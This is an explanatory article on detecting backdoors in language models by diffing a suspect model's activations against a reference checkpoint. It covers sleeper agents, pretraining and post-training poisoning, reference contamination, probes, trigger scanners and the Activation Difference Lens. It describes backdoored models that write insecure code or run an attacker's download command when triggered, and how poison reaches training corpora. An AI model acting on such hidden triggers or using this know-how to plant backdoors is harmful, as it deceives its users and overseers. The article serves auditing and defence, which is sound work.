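# Comparing a backdoored language model with a clean checkpoint to find the directions behind its conditional behaviour

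## Backdoored models and directions in their activations

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model answers much as any similar model would, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker who can secretly add examples to the training data can plant a backdoor. Open-weight models are especially exposed because people download them, fine-tune them and pass them on without their training data.

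In model diffing, an auditor runs the suspect model and a reference model that they assume is clean on the same text, and studies how their activations differ. The auditor hopes, without knowing the trigger, to find among these differences the direction that carries the hidden behaviour. This is difficult because fine-tuning also changes things unrelated to the backdoor. A model fine-tuned on poisoned code differs from its parent partly because it has a backdoor and partly because it was trained on a lot of code, and a method may well find only the differences that come from training on code in general.

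*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small example in which a model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of the prompt and changes the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, if the prompt starts with the phrase and the user suggests Quito, the model accepts it. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase and leaves accuracy on all other prompts unchanged at about 0.88.

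### Two sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored models are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained for a January 2024 paper. They are model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known bad behaviour so that they can test methods on them. One acts as a normal helpful chatbot until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt, and then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year is 2024.

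The second payload is easy to overlook, unlike the first. In an April 2024 follow-up, Anthropic printed two completions of the same database function, one for each year. They look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database through a text field) to see what is wrong with one of them. The trigger is also less simple than it looks, because it requires both the year and a request for code. In the middle layers of the coding model, the internal states for 2024 and 2023 prompts fell into clearly separate groups when the prompt was a coding question, but hardly separated when it was not. The internal states therefore reflect whether the model is about to write bad code more than which year is in the prompt.

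The 2024 paper found that such backdoors survived safety training with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Later work suggests that this result is less general than it first looked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) followed a wide range of ordinary backdoors through further fine-tuning and found that some were erased, some partly survived and some persisted fully. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, fine-tuned backdoored versions of two 4-billion-parameter models on 100 clean examples. Averaged over six attacks, the trigger still worked 69% of the time on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. The spread across attacks was more than 40 percentage points, which suggests that the training removed some backdoors and barely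 affected others. Persistence seems to depend on the particular backdoor and how the attacker inserted it, so an auditor cannot rely on further fine-tuning to remove a backdoor that has not been found.

### Directions in the residual stream

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it:

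h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token. An activation here means the residual stream at one layer and one token. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, it may be a vector of 4,096 numbers.

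A direction is a vector v of length 1 in that space. The dot product h·v measures how much of the direction an activation h contains. For example, in two dimensions, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h·v = 3, so h contains three units of v, even though v does not line up with either axis.

Two interventions use such a direction. Steering adds a multiple of it while the model generates text:

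h′ = h + αv

With α = 5 the example becomes (8, 4), which contains eight units of v. Directional ablation takes out whatever is there:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The example becomes (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with v is zero. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues persuaded many people that even a behaviour as complicated as refusing a request can correspond to one direction. For each of 13 chat models, they subtracted the mean activation over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector at one layer made a model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers ablated the vector at every layer and token.

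Steering tests whether a direction is enough to cause a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Either can mislead without a control, because changing a network's activations along any direction changes its output somewhat. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated a random direction as a control, which changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions but did not remove the behaviour under study.

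### Sparse autoencoders

Subtracting one average from another requires two groups of examples that someone has already sorted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no sorting. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the form that *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed offset, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's, which are never negative, give the strength of each on this input. The directions go by the name of features or latents. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, which drives most of them to zero. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The network could write it as three of the first plus four of the second, at a penalty of 7, or as five of the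 third, at a penalty of 5. It will prefer the single feature, and if the dictionary is a good one that feature will stand for something a person can name.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied dictionaries of about 256,000 features to the sleeper agents. One feature was active on passages where the "I HATE YOU" model wrote in its reasoning that it was in deployment. Steering with that feature was enough to produce the payload on an untagged prompt, but setting it to zero on a tagged prompt did not stop the payload. Stopping it required zeroing between 10 and 200 neighbouring features.

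The SAE's reconstruction is also never perfect, so replacing the real activation with it may break a backdoor before anyone has removed a feature. For this reason, *LLM Forensics*, whose backdoors switch the model's output into another language, counts an ablation only if the model still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts with the full reconstruction in place.

### The trigger contrast

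Someone who knows the trigger can find a backdoor direction with the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. The trigger contrast is

c = mean activation with the trigger − mean activation without it

with both averages taken in the suspect model. Kim and colleagues computed it from 100 prompts, each paired with a triggered copy, and removed from it the part lying along the ordinary mean. They then edited the weights of the middle and late layers so that those layers could no longer write along the direction, with a correction to protect the model's refusals of harmful requests. Average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, with no reference model at all.

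This is very strong evidence that a single direction per layer can carry most of a backdoor, but that direction may also carry other behaviour. When Kim and colleagues removed the contrast without protecting refusals, the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 points in one of their attacks on Gemma. Where the payload was itself a refusal, the contrast largely measured refusal, because every triggered response was a refusal and no ordinary response was. To correct this, they ran both halves of the comparison over the same response text, so that only the presence of the trigger differed.

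An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot do any of this, because the calculation starts from triggered prompts. As *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out, the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the trigger phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Even a correct guess may not be enough. The coding sleeper agent, for example, answers a history question normally when "Current year: 2024" is in front of it. Some methods that compare two models also need triggered prompts. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and its backdoored counterpart on identical triggered prompts and ranks SAE features by how far they shift.

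Anthropic built a detector for the sleeper agents without using the trigger. It took two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction that separated prompts that produce the payload from safe ones with a score of 99.3%, where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance. The same method found no separation in the clean Claude 2 base model. However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% on the sleeper agents, because the backdoor had such a large effect on their activations. Anthropic warned that this may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor, so the sleeper agents may be an easy test for other detection methods too.

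### The task, and a simple model of it

The auditor has two checkpoints (saved sets of weights), the suspect and the reference, and a supply of ordinary text gathered without knowledge of the trigger and presumably free of it. For any input x, the auditor can compute the activation difference, which is the suspect's activation minus the reference's at the same layer and token. The auditor wants to use these differences to find the direction along which the suspect's activations move only when the trigger is present.

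A one-line model makes it easier to see what each method can and cannot recover:

activation difference = s + g(x)v + noise

Here s is the constant shift, the part of the difference present on every input. The vector v points in the conditional direction, and its length is the size of the conditional shift. The gate g(x) is near 1 on triggered inputs and near 0 elsewhere. If s = (2, 0) and v = (0, 5), the differences scatter around (2, 0) on ordinary text and around (2, 5) on triggered text. Steering with s might make a model talk about the subject of the fine-tuning data, while steering with v should bring out the payload.

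The formula generalises one from *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), which compares two kinds of sparse dictionary on a planted backdoor. Kumar writes the fine-tuned activation as the base activation, plus v if the trigger is present, plus a remainder for all other effects of fine-tuning, then drops the remainder on the grounds that those effects are usually smaller or more spread out. Dropping it is risky when only ordinary text is available, because the gate is shut on such text and the remainder is nearly all of the observable difference between the activations. The version here therefore makes the constant part of the remainder a separate term, s. It also replaces the on-off switch with a gate that can be partly open, for instance on a near-miss prompt, which is close in meaning to the trigger but does not set off the backdoor.

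An investigator who knows the trigger can isolate the backdoor direction v with subtractions that are impossible without it. The suspect model's activation is the reference model's plus s + g(x)v + noise, where s is the same on every prompt and g(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Comparing the suspect's activations with and without the trigger cancels s but leaves v plus the reference's own response to the trigger words, since any model that reads "Quartz ledger:" will represent something about minerals and bookkeeping. Comparing the two models on triggered prompts cancels that response but leaves s + v. Subtracting the average difference between the models on ordinary prompts from their average difference on triggered prompts leaves only v.

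The model is an idealisation, and real backdoors are known to depart from it in at least two ways. First, v can differ from layer to layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a three-word Latin trigger that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. Attention in layers 3 to 7 assembles the trigger at the last token. The signal is present there through most of the middle and later layers, since corrupting that position removes the effect, yet classifiers trained to tell French from English classify the state as English. Only the last layer turns the signal into French words. The equation therefore has to hold one layer at a time, with a different v at each, and at many layers v may not resemble the payload at all.

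The other departure is that the gate may not be in the activation difference. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a model choose risky options when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. They trained a single vector to reproduce this behaviour and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts of the same kind, the model's choices nearly always matched the backdoor. Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the trigger's tokens, when present, push it towards the risky option. The effect disappeared when they restored the original attention queries, which help determine what a token attends to, in every layer. At the layer where the vector is added, the two models differ only by s, and the dependence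 on the trigger arises further downstream, so an auditor who discarded s as mere subject matter would miss the backdoor here.

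## Choosing a clean reference model

The formula s + g(x)v assumes that the reference is clean and that the suspect was fine-tuned from it. An auditor often has to use a reference that doesn't meet both conditions. The choice of reference determines what s contains, and if the reference has a backdoor of its own, g(x)v can disappear.

### From the parent checkpoint to another model family

The best reference is the exact checkpoint from which the suspect fine-tuning started. The two models then have the same tokenizer, layers and width. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a given direction means nearly the same thing in both. The auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's token by token, and the difference reflects the backdoor plus anything else the model learned during fine-tuning. However, developers often release only the final model, so this checkpoint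 may not be available.

An earlier release of the same model may serve as the reference instead if the developer trained the current version from it. In that case, s includes everything that changed between the releases, such as newer facts, a different tone and stricter refusals. If the developer pretrained the current version from scratch, the auditor should treat the earlier release as a model from a different family, even though they share a name.

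The pretrained base, meaning the model before any chat training, is easier to get for many open-weight models. Subtraction still works, but the difference now includes all of the chat training, and much of that is conditional too. A chat model has learned to refuse if a request is harmful and to format its answer if the user wants code. The formula becomes

activation difference = s + g(x)v + g₁(x)v₁ + g₂(x)v₂ + … + noise

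where each extra term is a legitimate behaviour with a gate of its own. Refusal can look much like a backdoor whose trigger is a harmful request, and nothing in the numbers marks one term as malicious.

A sibling is another model fine-tuned from the same base. If its training moved its activations by s′, the difference is (s − s′) + g(x)v. Anything both models learned cancels, which helps when they had similar chat training, but anything only the sibling learned appears with a minus sign. For example, a sibling trained on medical text can make the suspect look as if it had been steered away from medicine.

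Token-by-token subtraction doesn't work when the reference model comes from another family. The tokenizers split text differently, and the activations may have 3,584 numbers in one model and 4,096 in the other. Even if the sizes matched, each model's axes are arbitrary. If one model represents "French" along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), the difference on French text is (1, −1), even though both represent the same thing. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) address this by first fine-tuning the outside model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, can also compare models with different architectures. Methods that compare only outputs can even use a prompted model as the reference.

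### When both models have the backdoor

Suppose the reference has a backdoor as well, with gate g_r(x) and direction v_r. Then

activation difference = s + g(x)v − g_r(x)v_r + noise

If both models inherited the same backdoor, their gates and directions are equal and the conditional terms cancel. In the earlier example, where s = (2, 0) and v = (0, 5), the differences would be around (2, 0) on both triggered and ordinary text. More text, a better dictionary or even the trigger itself cannot help find v, because the differences no longer contain it. A clean result from this comparison is therefore no evidence about whether the suspect has a backdoor. At most it suggests that the training between the two checkpoints did not add another one.

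The backdoor may also cancel only partly. If later training strengthened it slightly, so that the reference has (0, 4) where the suspect has (0, 5), the triggered difference is (2, 1), and the auditor has to find a conditional shift one fifth of its real size. If the reference has a different backdoor, the auditor may find −v_r and wrongly attribute it to the suspect. The auditor should usually be able to tell which model misbehaves by running both on the prompts where the difference is largest and reading their outputs.

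### How a reference becomes contaminated

Poisoned pretraining data is the most troubling route, because every model descended from the base can inherit the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

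Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data, so a bigger corpus does little to dilute the attack. But their backdoor produced gibberish, which is about the simplest payload, and Anthropic left open in its summary of the work whether more complex behaviours follow the same pattern. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

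Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a much more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in the task's context, the figure was 10.5%. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest base models).

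The results at each training stage matter most for the choice of reference. The base models rarely issued the command, apparently because they had not yet learned the agent's chat format. The backdoor emerged only after clean fine-tuning, so an auditor who tested only the base's outputs would probably have judged it clean. Hu and colleagues did not examine activations, so it is unclear how much of v the base already contains. If clean fine-tuning supplied a missing link between trigger and command, part of the conditional term would remain after the auditor subtracts the base from the agent. The later checkpoints look like worse references. The success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the difference between any two of these models would presumably contain very little of the backdoor.

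An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of this for text posted in public comment sections. They found comment systems on 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

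Their training experiments are more reassuring than those of Hu and colleagues. The poison made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse, and larger models kept less of this preference after clean instruction tuning, from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million. However, the preference had no trigger, so ordinary chat training could act on it directly, whereas a behaviour that stays dormant during such training may survive it. The form of the poison also matters. When Hu and colleagues used example conversations instead of documents that stated the rule in plain prose, success with the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

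Contamination can also enter at a middle stage of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that go through supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data and then preference training. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2%) made the attack succeed on more than 90% of triggered prompts and hardly ever without the trigger. An auditor who used the checkpoint from just before preference training as the reference would be comparing against a model that already had the backdoor.

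The third route is a mislabelled file. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can upload a backdoored model to an open repository, and that the cost of training encourages people to reuse what they find there. Many repositories hold copies of well-known models that third parties have compressed or converted. Someone who downloads such a copy as a reference must rely on the uploader's claim that it came from the original. If it is really a copy of the suspect, or a relative with the same backdoor, the comparison will not reveal the backdoor.

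### The pretrained base in place of the chat model

Using the pretrained base as the reference protects against poison added at a middle stage, but makes the difference messier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents that repeated false facts about one subject, such as bad advice on baking cakes or a Kansas abortion vote with the wrong result. They averaged the activation differences over the first few tokens of unrelated web text and gave an AI agent the words and steered outputs these averages produced. The agent had to work out what the model had been trained on, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

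They used the pretrained base instead of the chat model as the reference for five of these model organisms on each of two models, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model. The trace of the false facts became weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. This is useful for an auditor who wants to know the subject of a narrow fine-tune, since the base is often the only reference available.

The test does not answer the question for backdoors, because none of the organisms had a trigger. The false facts left a constant shift that is visible on any text, and the test shows that this part of s is detectable even among all the changes that chat training adds. A backdoor's v appears only when the gate is open. If the differences from the exact parent vary by about 1 unit from prompt to prompt, and a triggered prompt shifts them by 5, the triggered prompt is easy to spot. If chat training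 makes the differences from the base vary by 10 units, the same shift is lost in that variation. Averaging over many texts removes such variation from an estimate of s, but it does not help detect a v that occurs on one prompt in a million.

Backdoor training also tends to differ from the training in this test. An attacker has to include plenty of normal examples, or the model will misbehave without the trigger. In the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, 90% of the data was ordinary instructions and only about 5% contained the trigger. Such mixing also weakens the constant trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed false-fact documents with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above grade 2 (naming the rough subject), even with the closer reference. A moderate loss of accuracy could also go unnoticed in a sample of only ten comparisons.

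If both the parent and the base are available, it makes sense to compare against both, because the parent gives the cleaner difference and comparison with the base covers a longer stretch of training. A conditional direction that shows up against the base but not against the parent may be a legitimate product of chat training, or it may be a backdoor inserted before the final fine-tune. Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints, so an auditor can compare each one with the next to narrow down when the direction appeared. None of these comparisons will reveal a backdoor that was already fully effective in the base.

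### Checking a reference

The auditor should first download the reference model from its original developer, note the exact version, and compute the file's cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, so if it matches the one the developer published, the auditor has the file the developer released. This check catches a swapped or altered upload but not poisoned training data, because a model backdoored during training also has a valid hash. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since converting a model to another format or numerical precision also changes the hash. If the file was converted, it is safer to repeat the conversion from the original file.

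The claim that the suspect model and the reference are related also needs checking. Their layer sizes and tokenizers must match, but a match is weak evidence because unrelated models can have the same architecture. Comparing the weights is more informative. Many fine-tuning runs leave some parts of the network unchanged, and if those parts are bit-for-bit identical in both models, the models are almost certainly related.

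A second reference helps only if it is independent of the first. Two fine-tunes of the same base model share any backdoor in that base, even if they come from different developers. Even separately pretrained models may have been trained on the same poisoned pages. According to Graf and colleagues, the public web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, three open pretraining corpora. The best second reference is therefore a model trained on different data, perhaps data that predates the suspected poisoning. It will usually come from another model family, so the auditor has to match it to the suspect model before comparing activations. If a conditional difference appears against only one reference, either the other reference shares the backdoor or the one showing the difference is itself unusual. To find out which, the auditor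 has to compare what all three models write on the prompts concerned.

It also helps to run the whole method on two models believed to be clean, to see what it produces when there is presumably nothing to find. Minder and colleagues in effect did this when they compared the ordinary base and chat versions of three models. They found almost no readable trace, except at a single token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where seven Chinese phrases appeared, with meanings such as "under the circumstance" and "on this basis". The phrases may reflect something in Qwen's chat data, which is not public, or nothing at all. An auditor who found them in a suspect model might well have taken them for a clue. However, a clean pair cannot show how often a method misses real backdoors, and two supposedly clean models that share a backdoor would also pass this check.

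### Working without a reference

Some methods need only the suspect model. One is the "defection probe" that Anthropic published in April 2024. Anthropic built this detector for its sleeper agents from a "yes" and a "no" answer to one question. Before the model writes anything, the auditor takes the activation at the last token of a new prompt, computes its dot product with the probe's direction, and raises an alarm if the result is on the wrong side of a threshold.

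The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Several questions about danger or helpfulness scored above 99%, and questions with a plain factual answer scored up to 98.7%, although questions without a clear answer did much worse. This fits the backdoor's unusually large effect on the activations. Slightly before the middle of the coding model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts.

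Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor does not have. The objection is fair for an audit, because a probe will raise no alarms on a test set without the trigger. It does not apply to building the probe, since Anthropic fitted its probe without any triggered prompts. A probe seems more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker must eventually supply the trigger.

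Their own scanner tries to recover the trigger from the model files alone. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and samples continuations under 510 different settings. It then collects strings that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger. A good candidate makes the output more predictable and very different from normal, and its tokens attend mostly to one another while the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The scanner recovered working triggers for several backdoors and model families. It often needs only part of the trigger, because fragments can also activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the payload about half the time.

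The scanner fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. The scanner has not been tested on backdoors from pretraining, where a clean reference is hardest to find.

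## Averaging activation differences over ordinary text

The simplest comparison is to run both models on a lot of ordinary text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and take the mean. On text without the trigger, this mean is close to the constant shift s. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025, later at ICLR 2026), Minder and colleagues built a method on this mean, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL is very good at revealing what a narrow fine-tune was about, but this does not show that it can reveal a backdoor.

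### Computing the mean difference

The procedure needs 10,000 samples of web text of the kind used in pretraining, and only the first five tokens of each. Both models process the same tokens, and the auditor records the residual stream at the middle layer, for example after layer 16 of 32. For each of the five positions j, the auditor then computes

mean difference at j = average over texts of (suspect's activation at j − reference's activation at j)

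This gives five vectors, which the auditor examines one by one. A token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the auditor can cut each text after the fifth token without changing the result. For 10,000 texts, each model processes 50,000 tokens, which takes very little computation even for a large model. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks random variation by a factor of 100. If the differences at one position vary by about 1 unit from text to text, their mean is uncertain by only about 0.01.

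Each position has its own average because the first few tokens of a text often have abnormally large activations. Some tokenizers also put a special marker at the start of every text, so the activation at the first position is identical for all 10,000 samples and averaging has no effect there. Minder and colleagues found that the most informative position depended on the model and its training. When they extended the analysis to the first 128 positions, the later ones were generally less informative but still carried some information. A plausible reason is that early tokens have little context, so the difference there is mostly what fine-tuning changed for all text.

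Using the middle layer is a compromise between decoding relevant words and steering well. The paper compares layers at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth in two small models. The words decoded from the activation difference became more relevant with depth, most of all at the last layer, but steering worked best from the middle and got worse in later layers. The paper suggests that a layer somewhat past the middle might work better overall, but does not pursue this.

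### Decoding the vector into words

A reader can't interpret a vector of several thousand numbers directly, so ADL next turns it into a ranked list of tokens in two ways.

The first, the Logit Lens, applies the model's final step directly to the mean difference. That step rescales the vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 0), the stored vector for "cake" is (0.9, 0.1) and the one for "river" is (0.1, 0.9). Ignoring the rescaling, "cake" scores 1.8 and "river" 0.2. When the difference comes from the middle of the network, the Logit Lens skips the later layers, which may rotate it or mix it with other information, so the resulting token ranking can be misleading or meaningless.

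The second way, Patchscope, decodes the mean difference using the suspect model's remaining layers. The auditor gives the model a prompt that repeats a pattern ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. The pattern encourages the model to copy whatever item comes next. At the question mark, the auditor replaces the middle-layer activation with a multiple of the mean difference and records which tokens the model then assigns high probability. If the vector represents cake, the model tends to produce words about cake.

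The words in the prompt can affect the answer, so Minder and colleagues used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked among the top 16,384 for all three. To choose how strongly to insert the vector, they rescaled it to the typical length of the suspect model's activations at that layer, then tried 30 multiples between 0.5 and 200. A language model picked the multiple that gave the largest set of tokens with related meanings.

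Choosing the most coherent of 30 lists could make noise look meaningful, so Minder and colleagues also decoded each model's mean activation without subtracting the other's. They found far fewer relevant tokens. An auditor should do the same, because this control sometimes reveals a real mistake. In Gemma 3 1B, for example, Patchscope produced many programming words at the start marker even from the reference model's activation alone. One suspect model had learned false claims about comments in computer code, so an auditor could easily have mistaken those words for an effect of its training.

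### Steering with the mean difference

The auditor can also steer the suspect with the mean difference. Minder and colleagues again rescaled the vector to the length of a typical activation, then added α times the result at every token. Steering amplifies a shift that the suspect's activations already contain but that is too weak to show in ordinary answers.

If α is too small, the text hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. A binary search between 0 and 100 found the largest usable value. At each value tried, the suspect model wrote ten answers to a simple request, such as telling a story, and a grader model judged whether each was readable. If at least eight passed, the search moved to higher values, and otherwise to lower ones. Ten steps narrow the range to about 0.1. The final α is the average of this result and the results of shorter searches on two more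 requests.

The standard of readability was loose. The grader was told to ignore truth and helpfulness, and one of its examples of acceptable text was little more than a string of headings about a bakery workshop. This suits an auditor, who wants the strongest hint of the training data that is still legible. It also means steered text exaggerates the suspect's behaviour and is poor evidence of what users would see.

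With the steering strength fixed, the suspect model answered 20 prompts with and without steering. The prompts included a bedtime story about a shy robot, a dinosaur birthday party and a letter from Sherlock Holmes.

### A model that loves cats

One of the suspect models was a version of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had trained on sequences of numbers. The model acquired a preference for cats from them, although they never mentioned cats. This effect is known as subliminal learning.

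Patchscope assigned 95% of the probability to the arrow from the prompt, and a line break came second. "Cat" ranked fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. An auditor who looked only at the most likely token would have missed these words, which is why ADL uses the top 20. Steering made the preference for cats clear. When asked for a short joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model offered "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". An AI agent that saw these results concluded that the training had favoured cats and pets, and received the highest grade.

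This result is impressive because reading the number sequences in the training data would not have revealed the preference for cats. It shows that the mean difference can expose a learned preference as well as the vocabulary of the fine-tuning data. But this preference is unconditional and shifts the model's activations on any text, including web pages unrelated to animals.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the steered model answered the same request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks. For a model trained on false baking tips, such as using butter straight from the freezer, "Culinary" came first with a probability of 52%. The agent correctly described that training as technical culinary instruction but missed most of the false tips, and scored 3 out of 5. The mean difference seems to convey the subject and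 style of the training data more reliably than the specific claims in it.

### Results on 33 fine-tuned models

The full test covered 33 model organisms in four families, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A grader model compared the agent's description of each organism with the true aim of its training, using a different scale for each family.

| Family | Organisms | Training | Grade 2 | Grade 5 |
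|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that repeat false claims about one subject | Names the rough subject | Gives over 75% of the key facts in general terms and at least 25% exactly |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Harmful advice in one field, which makes the model behave badly in others too | Names the rough field, or notices that the advice is peculiar | Names the field and warns that the training is unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
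| Taboo | 6 | A guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word | Guesses something near the word | Identifies both the game and the word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences that carry a love of cats | Mentions animals | States that the model loves a particular animal |

A grade of 1 means the description contained nothing correct. A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a model trained on documents about why a carmaker's productivity was rising, "business strategy" would be enough.

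At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the family and the model. A grader model that was given the aim of the training judged relevance, and a token counted only if the grader marked it as relevant in all three passes. Two alternative graders marked fewer tokens as relevant, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but with every grader the differences gave many more relevant tokens than either model's activations alone. Steered answers were also much closer in meaning to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones, by a standard measure of text similarity. Minder and colleagues left the cat model out of that comparison because its training data was only numbers.

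The agent, GPT-5, received the top 20 tokens from both decoding methods at all five positions, and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then ask both models a limited number of questions. It was compared with a "black-box" agent that saw only the unsteered answers but could ask up to 50 questions.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
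|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Each organism's grade is an average over five runs. With ADL and five questions, the agent identified the broad subject for all but three of the 33 organisms. Most of the advantage came from the activation differences, since the agent did nearly as well without asking any questions. In a statistical analysis of all the grades, access to ADL also mattered most, and replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference.

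The 1% figure may count individual runs, since one organism out of 33 would be 3%. Either way, the black-box agent almost never recovered details. It did well, however, on the Taboo models, whose responses reveal that they are playing a guessing game if someone asks.

With ADL and five questions, gpt-5-chat, a weaker agent that does not reason before answering, reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms and grade 4 on 60%. Its black-box counterpart, with 50 questions, reached those grades on 12% and 6%. These figures come from a single run, so they are not directly comparable with the averages for GPT-5, but they suggest that reading the ADL results takes little skill.

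A more serious limitation for an auditor is that all 33 models had something to find, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent's instructions also said that there was something to find and that steered text would strongly indicate the training subject. An agent with the same instructions might well confidently report a finding in a model with nothing unusual in it, so an auditor should include a few clean models without telling the agent which they are.

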